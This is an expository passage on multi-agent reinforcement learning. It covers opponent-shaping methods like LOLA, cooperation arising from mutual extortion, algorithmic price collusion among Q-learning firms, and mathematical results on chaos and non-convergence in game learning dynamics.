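Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the total discounted rewards they can expect. A naive learner changes θ₁ in whichever direction raises V₁ fastest:

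θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁

Here α is the size of the step, and ∇₁ stands for the slope with respect to θ₁. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take a naive step of its own, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, where η is the size of that step. It then tries to raise the reward it will get after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For small steps, the rule becomes

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The last term is the product of ∇₂V₁, which measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂, which measures how much agent 1 can change the direction of agent 2's learning.

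A simple example shows how the extra term can turn defection into cooperation. Agent 2 does agent 1 a favour with probability y, and agent 1 returns each favour with probability x. A favour costs 1 point to do and is worth 3 to receive, so

V₁ = 3y − xy and V₂ = 3xy − y

Suppose that x and y are both 0.5. The slope of V₁ with respect to x is −y = −0.5, so a naive agent 1 learns to return fewer favours. Once x falls below one third, doing favours no longer benefits agent 2, so it stops. If agent 1 uses LOLA, it adds the extra term to its slope. Agent 1 gains 3 − x = 2.5 points per unit increase in y, and each unit increase in x adds 3 to the slope that agent 2 follows. With η = 0.1, the extra term is 0.1 × 2.5 × 3 = 0.75. The total is −0.5 + 0.75 = +0.25, so agent 1 learns to return more favours.

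In the endless prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents scored −1.06 per round on average, close to the −1 for constant cooperation. Most of them learned tit-for-tat: Foerster and colleagues put the probability of this at 81%, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. They then paired agents with different learning rules, including a "second-order" version of LOLA which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. The table shows the average score per round of the agent named on the left:

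| Agent | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

A naive learner would do better against either of these two opponents by switching to LOLA. The second-order agent did worse than ordinary LOLA against both. In this game, looking one level deeper into how the rival learns didn't help, although Ngo expects agents to benefit from looking further ahead than their rivals.

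Foerster and colleagues also trained neural networks on the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners took every coin they could, which gives both an expected score of zero. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. This share fell to about 60% when each agent had to infer the other's policy from its behaviour instead of reading the policy's parameters directly.

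A real competitor usually wouldn't share those numbers, and it might not be a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA's assumptions are wrong when both agents use it. Each acts as if it could shape the other without having to adapt in turn, which the paper calls "arrogant" behaviour. *LOQA* (2024) describes several attempts to repair the method, including one that mixes LOLA with a more stable rule. LOLA's designers wrote this foresight into the learning rule, so LOLA isn't evidence that competition teaches agents to predict how their opponents will learn.

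### Cooperation through mutual extortion

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate without building in such a prediction, by changing the agents' training partners.

Weis and colleagues had their agents play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. The threshold is again 0.5. The number of rounds was fixed, but they considered 100 enough for their small networks to play much as they would in an endless game.

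Each learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent. In the other half it faced a fixed opponent defined by five random probabilities, like the policies in Foerster and colleagues' experiment. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it had, so it had to infer this from the moves. Its network could use the full history of the game.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. One was a standard method that reinforces successful moves. The other trains a network to predict how the game will continue, including the co-player's moves and the rewards. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, then makes each move more or less likely according to how well it turned out:

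new probability ∝ predicted probability × exp(β × estimated value)

The designer sets β, which controls how strongly the simulations affect the choice. Before training began, this network had also learned from 200,000 games between random fixed opponents.

Agents trained with either algorithm learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then removed one part of the design at a time. In one variant, the agents met only other learning agents. In the other, they still met both learning agents and fixed opponents, but were told at the start who their opponent was, including a fixed opponent's five probabilities. In both variants, the agents ended up defecting against each other. Weis and colleagues argue that cooperation depended on the agents having to learn about each other during the game.

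### How extortion turns into cooperation

An agent that adapts to its opponent during a game can be exploited by an opponent that knows how to reward it. In one example of what game theorists call extortion, a player cooperates with probability 0.8 if its opponent cooperated in the last round, and defects if its opponent defected. An opponent that always cooperates earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 per round. Always defecting would earn nothing in the long run, and alternating would earn 0.3, so always cooperating is the best reply. The extorting player then earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 per round, which is twice what its opponent earns and more than it would get from mutual cooperation.

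Weis and colleagues tested their explanation in three steps, using the algorithm that simulates future rounds:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed opponents. It learned to identify an opponent's strategy within a game and switch to the best reply, with no change to its weights.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, drawing the frozen one into cooperating on unfair terms and taking the larger share of the points.
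3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within each game and then in their weights as training went on.

Two players who both follow the 0.8 rule without adapting soon get stuck in mutual defection and earn nothing. But each player's rule would reward the other with a higher payoff for cooperating, so if both adapt, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

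When agents train with the full mixture of opponents, these steps happen together. Playing the random opponents keeps rewarding an agent for adapting during the game, which makes it vulnerable to extortion by the other learning agents. The learning agents' attempts to extort each other lead them to cooperate. Partway through training, the agents tried to extort each other in the opening rounds and cooperated more later in the game. They mostly defected once they identified a fixed opponent that didn't return cooperation.

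This fits the evidence from Hanabi and Overcooked that agents learn to adapt when their partners vary. It also makes flexibility, one of Ngo's traits of agency, a cause of cooperation. Unlike human altruism, this cooperation involves no concern for the other player, because each agent still pursues only its own points. It also doesn't seem to require planning, because the agents trained with the standard method learned to cooperate without any simulated rounds to consult.

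That method was less reliable in the third step. Its agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later collapsed into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues also tuned its training settings separately for each experiment. They prove that their own algorithm has at least one stable point under certain assumptions, but the proof doesn't show that agents cooperate there.

A more serious limit is that every experiment used the two-player prisoner's dilemma. Weis and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could work for large language models, which adapt to what they read and have learned from many kinds of text. But in a larger world, an agent may not be able to tell whether its co-player has defected, and agents with random policies would mostly wander aimlessly instead of providing a useful variety of opponents. With three or more players, defecting to punish one defector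 also hurts the others.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

Two firms that sell similar products face something like a prisoner's dilemma. Both would earn more if both kept their prices high, but each can win customers by undercutting the other. If both keep prices high, they solve their social dilemma at their customers' expense. Economists call this collusion, and it is typically illegal under competition law only when the firms have explicitly agreed to it.

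Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing programs could learn to do this without communicating. In their main experiment, two simulated firms chose among 15 prices in every period, and each remembered both firms' last prices. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 combinations of a situation and a price. Each firm kept a table, Q, with an estimate of the long-run profit from each combination. After charging price a in situation s, the firm corrected one entry:

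Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α × (profit + γ × the best estimate for the next situation)

This method is called Q-learning. The firms chose prices at random at first and gradually shifted to those rated best in their tables.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is the profit at the competitive equilibrium and 100% is what the two firms would earn as a single monopoly. The firms reached between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. Groups of three or four firms colluded less, but still substantially.

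Longer horizons favoured cooperation in this market, unlike in Gathering. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. In theory, grim trigger can sustain cooperation here only if the discount factor is above about 0.4. The result roughly agrees, although profits began to fall while the discount factor was still well above that threshold.

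High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the firms might have failed to learn that they could earn more by undercutting. To distinguish the two, the researchers forced one firm to cut its price for a single period. The other firm cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to their old prices. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness. In about half of the runs in one of the main settings, neither firm could have gained by changing its strategy, given what the other had learned.

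### Could it happen in a real market?

The most common objection is that the programs learn too slowly. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if prices change once an hour. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this but note that prices start to rise much earlier. They deliberately chose a slow method because they wanted to show what such programs can eventually learn.

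*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) repeated the experiment with a newer algorithm that uses neural networks. A Q-learning firm that tries a price learns only about that price in that situation, whereas the newer algorithm also updates its estimates for similar prices. Some pairs of firms reached high prices within about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years if prices change hourly. In 36% of the cases tested, the rival's response made a one-period price cut unprofitable. The simulated market was as simple as before, with constant costs per unit, predictable demand and no new firms entering.

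Real markets also provide some evidence. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that profit margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms. When only one station adopted an algorithm, its margins didn't change significantly. Margins took a couple of years to rise, much as they do when people collude. This is a good reason to worry about prices, but it doesn't show that the stations' software learned to collude the way the simulated firms did.

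It is also unclear how many firms use programs that learn. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a survey in which 27% of companies that sell repricing software described their algorithms as self-learning. According to the paper, Q-learning is too slow to train in a live market. A firm could still train its program in a simulation first, or write a collusive strategy by hand.

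### Do the programs really punish each other?

The dispute has recently shifted from speed to whether the programs learn to punish at all. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning firms in the same simulated market. They again found high prices, on average 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They also found the same apparent punishment. When they forced one firm to cut its price, the other firm's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and both prices later recovered in 1,006.

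They then froze the policies and examined them more closely:

- When they forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival, the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Epivent and Lambin had found the same pattern earlier.
- In 914 pairs, the two policies led back to the same price or cycle of prices from every possible starting point. Prices in these pairs would therefore recover after any disturbance, whatever caused it.
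- When the firms faced a scripted rival that would cooperate until they undercut it and then punish them forever, 77% undercut it within four periods and never regained its cooperation.

The firms could also have profited by cheating. A single price cut followed by a return to the old policy lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues would predict. But a firm that knew its rival's policy and planned the best series of prices against it would have earned 17.5% more on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the firms kept their prices high because they stopped experimenting before discovering how to profit from undercutting.

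This may also explain why these independent learners "cooperate" when the ones in the prisoner's dilemma defect. The naive learners in Foerster and colleagues' experiment had good estimates of how any small change in their policy would affect their reward, so they soon learned that defecting raised it. A Q-learning firm has information only about the prices it has tried. An experiment in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) fits this account. Programs that received information about what every price would have earned settled on competitive prices, while programs that received only the results of their own choices settled on higher ones. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that even cruder programs, which estimate demand with a faulty model and then choose the best price, can systematically overcharge without any means of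 punishment.

Frick's results suggest the opposite, since some of the newer programs seemed to have learned punishments that worked. However, Frick tested one-period price cuts, and most of the Q-learning pairs also passed that test, even though a longer plan would have beaten them. Researchers could determine whether the newer programs have the same weakness by computing the best long plan against each one. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) looks for similar signs of reward and punishment in language models that set prices.

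Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have fairly strong evidence about Q-learning, but they studied one simulated market and trained most of their pairs of agents for a fixed time instead of until the agents' behaviour was stable. When they trained five pairs to the original standard of stability, the best plan for cheating still gained 10.4%.

If each firm had learned to punish undercutting, it would carry that strategy into any market it entered. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired firms from different training runs with learning switched off, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues had earlier run a similar test with learning switched on, and the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before partly recovering over tens of thousands of periods. A regulator might therefore be able to break up the arrangement, at least temporarily, by having one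 program replaced or retrained.

The same result makes the problem hard to detect in advance. In the simulated market, a product costs 1 to make, and the competitive price is about 1.47. Programs that had trained together charged about 1.78, but they charged only about 1.53 on average against an unfamiliar competitor. A regulator who tested each program against an unfamiliar competitor would have found almost no sign of a problem.

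## Why is learning among several agents hard to predict?

Some of the clearest evidence about predicting interaction effects comes from games so small that researchers can write down every payoff and every step of the learning. Even in these games, two learners may never settle on a strategy, may settle on one that depends on tiny differences at the start, or may follow a path that nobody could predict for long. These are separate problems, since two learners that repeat the same cycle of strategies forever never settle but are easy to predict.

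### A contest that spirals outwards

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins a point from the second if the coins match, and loses a point if they differ. Let x be the probability that the first player shows heads minus the probability that it shows tails, and let y be the same for the second player. The first player's expected payoff is then

f(x, y) = xy

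and the second player's is −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both show heads half the time.

Suppose both players learn by following the gradient, which means that each changes its strategy in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest. The slope of xy with respect to x is y, and the slope of −xy with respect to y is −x. With a step of size η, the players therefore make these changes at the same moment:

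x ← x + ηy
y ← y − ηx

The squared distance from the equilibrium after the step is

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

because the two terms in xy cancel. The distance therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step, wherever the players start. For η = 0.1 the factor is about 1.005, and the distance doubles in about 139 steps. Players who start at a distance of 0.1 need fewer than 500 steps to reach the edge, where one of them always shows the same side.

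Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. With η = 0.01, the players' distance from the equilibrium doubles in about 13,900 steps, and in the limit of infinitely small steps they circle it at a constant distance. This is about the simplest form of non-stationarity, since each player keeps responding to a strategy that is changing.

The spiral is still easy to forecast, so it doesn't by itself make learning unpredictable. If an estimate of the starting point is wrong by 1% of the distance from equilibrium, the forecast a few hundred steps later is also wrong by 1% of the new distance, because the error and the distance grow at the same rate.

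### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found that it can happen in rock-paper-scissors. In their model, learning is a smooth process without separate steps, and each player changes how often it uses a move according to how well the move is doing:

growth rate of a move = the move's expected payoff − the player's average payoff

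Under the usual rules, a tie scores zero, and the simulated players followed regular loops around the equilibrium. The researchers then changed the rules so that one player gains ε points from a tie and the other loses ε. The game is still zero-sum, and at equilibrium both players still use each move a third of the time. But with ε = 0.25 or 0.5, some paths became chaotic, meaning that two paths that start almost at the same point move apart exponentially fast.

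Regular and chaotic paths lie very close together. In one set of simulations with ε = 0.5, the second player began with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. The path was chaotic if the first player began with 50% rock, 4% paper and 46% scissors, and regular if it began with 50% rock, 5% paper and 45% scissors. Sato and colleagues say it is impossible to know in advance which kind of path will follow from an arbitrary starting point.

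### What chaos does to a forecast

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures how fast nearby paths separate. A small error e₀ in the estimate of the starting point grows to roughly e₀ × exp(λt) after a time t. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches 0.1, it lasts for a time of about

t = ln(0.1 / e₀) / λ

In the most chaotic of the published rock-paper-scissors examples, λ was 0.0616. The unit of time is such that a move earning 1 point more than average becomes about 2.7 times as common in one unit. The forecast would last this long:

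| Error in the starting estimate | Time until the error reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37 |
| 0.001 | 75 |
| 0.000001 | 187 |
| 0.000000001 | 299 |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 112 units of time. On a regular path, errors grow roughly in proportion to time, so the same improvement would make the forecast last about a thousand times longer.

Some features of the game are predictable even when play is chaotic. In this model, each player's long-run average payoff equals the equilibrium payoff on every path, regular or chaotic. A forecaster could therefore predict the players' long-run scores without knowing how often either of them will play rock at a given time. The general pattern of play can be predictable too. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) reconstructed the learning equations of a chaotic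 version of the game, and cross-sections of the reconstructed motion were almost indistinguishable from the true ones.

Sato and colleagues also conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at an equilibrium or in chaos. They reason that if an opponent's learning follows a regular path, an agent with even a crude ability to extrapolate can predict and exploit it, while equilibrium and chaos leave nothing to exploit. If they are right, and competition makes agents more flexible, as Ngo expects, then competition may also make agents harder for an outside observer to forecast. However, the conjecture is unproven, and the learners in their own study couldn't extrapolate at all.

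### More moves and more players

Rock-paper-scissors with uneven ties could be an oddity. To find out how common such behaviour is, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games with 50 moves per player and random payoffs. Their players used a learning rule that economists have found to be a reasonable approximation of how people learn in games:

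attraction of a move ← (1 − α) × old attraction + the move's expected payoff
probability of a move ∝ exp(β × attraction)

The number α sets how quickly a player forgets, and β sets how strongly it favours the moves that have done best. The researchers also varied how much the players' interests conflicted, from zero-sum games to games in which their payoffs were unrelated.

Learning tended to settle when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly, and to cycle or become chaotic when the payoffs were unrelated and the players had long memories. In the most complicated cases, players could choose a move very often for a while and then almost never, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷².

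The chaos in these games can also have many dimensions, so a forecaster would need many numbers to describe the players' current state. With few dimensions, the forecaster can look for a past moment that resembled the present and see what happened next. If each number has ten distinguishable values, three numbers give 1,000 possible situations, which the players might soon revisit, but twenty give 10²⁰, and the forecaster would almost never find a match. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are inherently unlearnable, because any learning method the players use will lead to chaos of this kind.

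Adding players makes it harder still for learning to settle. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to p players. For unrelated payoffs and a very large number of moves, they calculated that the players settle on a single equilibrium only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718. The square root is what one would expect if the other p − 1 players' changes added up like independent disturbances. The last column of the table applies the formula to players who forget 5% of their past experience at each step, on the model's own scale of payoffs:

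| Players | Smallest α/β at which they settle | Largest β if α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 16.4 | 0.003 |

To settle, a hundred players would have to respond to their experience about a tenth as strongly as two players. As the number of players goes to infinity, the range of conditions under which they settle shrinks to nothing.

How hard learning is to predict depends on the number of players as well as on whether they compete. In a zero-sum game between two players with very many moves, learning settles if the players forget even a little of the past. With three or more players, learning in zero-sum games can be chaotic even when the players forget some of the past. Chess and Go have two players, so experience with them may be a poor guide to what happens when many AIs compete.

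The calculation for large groups is hard to check directly, because a game for ten players with ten moves each has a hundred billion payoffs. Sanders and colleagues therefore simulated at most five players, with four moves each. Their formula matched the simulations well for two players with 50 moves each, and less well for five players with four moves each.

### Which equilibrium will they reach?

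When players have interests in common, learning is more likely to settle, but often there are several equilibria where it could do so. Suppose we change matching pennies so that both players win a point when the coins match and lose one when they differ. Both payoffs are now xy, and the updates become

x ← x + ηy
y ← y + ηx

Adding and subtracting the two lines shows that each step multiplies the sum x + y by 1 + η and the difference x − y by 1 − η. The players' disagreement therefore shrinks towards zero, while any slight shared leaning towards heads or tails grows.

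With η = 0.1, players who start at x = 0.011 and y = −0.010 will both show heads every time after about 80 steps, while players who start at x = 0.010 and y = −0.011 will both show tails. The two outcomes are equally good and the rules favour neither, so a forecaster who knows only the rules can do no better than guess between them.

A neural network's starting point depends on the random seed, a number that determines the initial weights and other chance events in training. Different seeds may be why Hanabi agents from separate training runs coordinated poorly. Anyone with the seed and the program could find out which convention the agents would adopt, but perhaps only by running the whole training.

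*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which part of the outcome is predictable. A large population of drivers chooses between two roads, and each road gets slower as more people use it. Suppose that the roads are equally fast when 60% of drivers take the first one. If the population consists of two equally large groups, there are infinitely many equilibria, including one in which 60% of each group takes the first road and another in which 40% of one group and 80% of the other do. When learning settles, the drivers' starting habits decide which equilibrium they reach, so one can forecast the total traffic on each road but not how much of it comes from each group.

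Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, worked out what happens in every kind of game with two players and two moves each. Players who adapt quickly typically behave as follows:

| Kind of game | Example | What quick learners do |
|---|---|---|
| A single equilibrium without random choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Settle close to that equilibrium |
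| Two equilibria without random choice | Both players want their coins to match | Settle close to one of the two |
| Best replies that go round in a circle | Matching pennies | Cycle, or move chaotically |

How well interaction effects can be predicted depends heavily on the structure of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it is easy to predict from the payoffs that naive learners will both defect.

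### No simple rule always reaches equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no learning rule in a very broad class, however well designed, leads to an equilibrium in every game. These rules are uncoupled, meaning that a player's next change depends on everyone's current strategies and on its own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Most of the learners in the earlier experiments were roughly uncoupled, since each learned from its own reward. LOLA is an exception, because it uses the other agent's payoffs to predict what that agent will learn.

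The proof works even for games with only one equilibrium. One of its examples has three players with two moves each. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. The only equilibrium is for all three to choose at random with equal chances. The argument then goes like this:

1. Player 1's equilibrium strategy has to leave player 3 with no preference between its two moves, so it depends on player 3's payoffs. If one of player 3's two ways of differing from player 1 became worth 10% more, player 1's equilibrium probability for one of its moves would rise from 0.50 to about 0.52, while the other two players' strategies would stay the same.
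2. Player 1 doesn't know player 3's payoffs, so under an uncoupled rule it must behave identically in both games.
3. When the others are at one half, player 1 would have to stay at 0.50 in the original game and at 0.52 in the altered one. The same holds for every other nearby value, so its rule must leave it wherever it is.
4. If player 1 drifts away from 0.50, then, its own rule doesn't pull it back. The same is true of players 2 and 3.
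5. It follows that the growth rates of small disturbances around the equilibrium add up to zero. They can't all be negative, so the equilibrium is not stable in the way that the theorem requires.

The theorem applies to smooth rules without randomness, however sophisticated they are. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules can still succeed in special families of games. In a two-player zero-sum game, for example, each player can work out the other's payoffs from their own.

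Randomness can also help. In a later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) showed that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find an equilibrium in which no one chooses at random, if the game has one. This search is guaranteed to succeed eventually, but we can infer little from that guarantee about how long it will take.

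### Would it help to share payoffs?

Knowing each other's payoffs would not solve the problem in every game. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that some games have no continuous, deterministic rule that converges to the set of equilibria from every starting point, even if the rule uses every player's payoffs. They require only that players already at an equilibrium stay there. By convergence they mean that some quantity keeps falling until the players reach an equilibrium.

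In one example game, two players have three moves each, and the equilibria form a closed loop. The space of possible strategies has no holes. If every learning path ran downhill to the loop, one could continuously shrink the whole space onto a thin ring around the loop. That is impossible for the same reason that one can't shrink a drum's skin onto its rim without tearing it, so some learning paths must not run downhill to the loop.

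Whether a learning rule counts as convergent depends on the definition of convergence. Milionis and colleagues discuss a rule under which the players always stop somewhere on such a loop. However, the paths lead away from one side of the loop and across to the other. Tiny nudges could therefore move the players along the loop, back to the first side, and then across again. No quantity could fall throughout such a round trip, so the rule does not count as convergent.

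Games with a loop of equilibria are also extremely rare, and almost any small change to the payoffs breaks the loop. For every game without such a coincidence in its payoffs, the paper gives a rule that does converge, which is to compute an equilibrium in advance and then move straight towards it. Players who follow this rule are acting on a known answer more than they are learning. The paper also extends the impossibility result to approximate equilibria in a family of games that isn't vanishingly rare, but only under the stronger assumption that players stay put at every approximate equilibrium.

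### The cost of computing an equilibrium

Computing the answer in advance is a problem of its own. Computer scientists know of no efficient way to find an equilibrium in general games, and the time that the best known methods need grows exponentially with the size of the game. The task belongs to a group of problems called PPAD-complete. An efficient method for any one of them would solve them all, and most researchers doubt that there is one. (Two-player zero-sum games are much easier, because a standard technique called linear programming solves them efficiently.)

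The difficulty of computing an equilibrium limits learning agents as well as forecasters. If a practical learning rule quickly reached an equilibrium in every game, simulating it on a computer would be an efficient method for computing equilibria, which nobody has found. If experts are right that the hardest problems in PPAD have no efficient algorithm, then in some games any practical learning rule must be slow or fail to reach an equilibrium. In a large game, a forecaster may also be unable to compute an equilibrium faster than the agents can reach one.

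In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) suggest predicting the chain recurrent set instead of an equilibrium. This set contains, roughly, the states that learners could keep returning to with arbitrarily small nudges. It describes cycles better than an equilibrium does, but the prediction can be very loose. When matching-pennies players learn in infinitely small steps, they can circle the equilibrium at any distance, so the set includes all those circles and excludes almost nothing.

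### When averages are predictable

One reply to these negative results is that average behaviour often stays within strict limits even when the learning never settles. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single move in every round. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

Suppose two such learners play a zero-sum game, each has a regret of at most r per round, and the first player has earned u per round on average. The first player could earn at most u + r per round by playing any fixed move against the second player's average strategy, and would earn at least u − r by playing its own average strategy against any fixed move. If both played their average strategies, neither could gain more than 2r per round by deviating, so the averages are close to an equilibrium.

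Multiplicative weights, a common learning rule, has a standard bound on regret per round of √(2 ln N / T), where N is the number of moves, T is the number of rounds, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. In rock-paper-scissors, the bound is about 0.015 after 10,000 rounds, so the average strategies are within 0.03 points per round of equilibrium. The bound requires a suitable learning rate, which must be smaller in longer games.

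In games with more than two players or with mixed motives, low regret guarantees much less. The average pattern of joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed move. A game can have many such equilibria, so the guarantee may not narrow down the outcome much.

An average can also hide bad results. Suppose two identical roads each take as many minutes to drive as the percentage of drivers using them. If the drivers split evenly, everyone takes 50 minutes. If they swing between 80% on one road and 80% on the other, each road still carries 50% on average, but the average journey takes 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 minutes. Bielawski and colleagues proved a similar result for drivers who learn too quickly. Average traffic on each road converges to its equilibrium value even when the learning is chaotic, but the average travel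 time is higher than at equilibrium.

### Learning slowly enough

Choosing between two roads is a potential game, which means that a single quantity, the potential, moves in the same direction whenever any driver switches to a faster road. If the drivers adjust slowly, the potential keeps falling until they reach an equilibrium. Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, give the exact limit for drivers who use multiplicative weights. If x is the share of drivers on the first road today, tomorrow's share is

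x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b)))

where b is the share at equilibrium and a is the strength of the drivers' reaction to congestion. Close to equilibrium, the rule multiplies any deviation by 1 − ab(1 − b) each day. Suppose that b = 0.4. With a = 5 the multiplier is −0.2, so one percentage point too many on the first road becomes 0.2 points too few the next day, and the traffic settles. With a = 10 the multiplier is −1.4, and each correction overshoots by more than the last. The limit is a = 2 / (b(1 − b)), or about 8.3 in this case.

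The strength of the reaction, a, is proportional to both total traffic and how strongly each driver responds. If traffic doubles, drivers must respond half as strongly to stay below the limit. A population whose learning has been stable for years could therefore become unstable just by growing.

A population may not reach an equilibrium even when that equilibrium is stable. When Metaxas and Sapsis gave the drivers a memory of the risk of rare accidents, a stable equilibrium could coexist with cycles and chaos. In those cases, whether the traffic settled depended on where it started.

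### Looking a little way ahead

A small change to the learning rule also stops the spiral in matching pennies. In an optimistic update, a player assumes that the slope will change again by as much as it changed in the last step. Writing x₋ and y₋ for the previous values, the rule becomes

x ← x + η(2y − y₋)
y ← y − η(2x − x₋)

To see the effect, combine the two players' positions into a complex number, z = x + iy, so that the pair of rules becomes z ← z − iη(2z − z₋). If z is multiplied by a constant factor m at each step, then m must satisfy

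m² − (1 − 2iη)m − iη = 0

The larger of the two solutions has a squared size of (1 + √(1 − 4η²)) / 2, which is below 1 for any η between 0 and ½. For η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium eventually shrinks by about 0.5% per step and halves in about 137 steps, whereas under the ordinary rule it doubles in 139 steps. In this game, a little anticipation of the rival makes learning settle, so its outcome is easier to predict.

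Optimistic updates don't stabilise learning in every game. *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that an optimistic version of multiplicative weights can be chaotic in games where the players have a common interest. A designer who adopted optimistic updates to stabilise competitive training might therefore destabilise training on a cooperative task.

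### Forgetting the past

The same paper studies what happens when drivers give less weight to old experience. A number σ between 0 and 1 sets how much they forget, and drivers with σ = 1 respond only to the latest costs. When drivers react very strongly to congestion, almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle if the equilibrium share b is between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ), and their behaviour is chaotic if b is outside this range.

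| Forgetting (σ) | Equilibrium shares that lead to a two-day cycle |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43% to 57% |
| 0.5 | 33% to 67% |
| 0.75 | 20% to 80% |

When the equilibrium share is 40%, forgetting prevents chaos if σ is above one third. The traffic becomes predictable but doesn't settle, because drivers all crowd onto one road and then the other, which is a poor outcome.

Pangallo and colleagues found that players who forget quickly and respond weakly settle into choosing almost at random, possibly far from any equilibrium. Forgetting also doesn't always prevent chaos. In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, simulated rock-paper-scissors players whose memories decayed could still cycle or become chaotic.

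### Do these results apply to large networks?

The results about random games describe what typically happens when the payoffs of different outcomes are unrelated, which is rarely true of real games. In Go, many moves lead to similar results, and the real games that Czarnecki and colleagues sampled had a common structure that some invented games lacked. Galla and Farmer suggest estimating whether learning will settle in a particular game by finding its place in their diagram, because any game is a possible draw from the random ones. But a game that people play could be an extremely unlikely draw, and its special structure might be what makes it learnable.

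Neural networks also learn differently from the players in most of these models. Those players have a separate probability for each move and learn exactly what every move would have earned on average. A neural network learns from a limited sample of games, and changing its weights to improve one response also changes its responses in other situations. Sanders and colleagues expect noise to make complicated behaviour more common, but they left noise out when they studied games with many players. They also stress that they tested only one family of learning rules.

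The impossibility theorems depend less on the details of the learner, but they show only that a given kind of learning rule fails in some games. They don't show that StarCraft or a market is one of those games, and the theorem by Milionis and colleagues does not cover learning with random steps, which is how neural networks usually learn.

The reassuring results are just as hard to apply to large networks. A guarantee about regret is useful only if the learner achieves low regret, and nobody can check a large network against every strategy it might have used. KataGo learned to play Go, a two-player zero-sum game, where the theory is most favourable, and still lost most of its games to an adversary that amateurs can beat. The mathematics gives good reason not to assume that learning among many agents will be predictable, but it can't show that any particular group of networks is chaotic.

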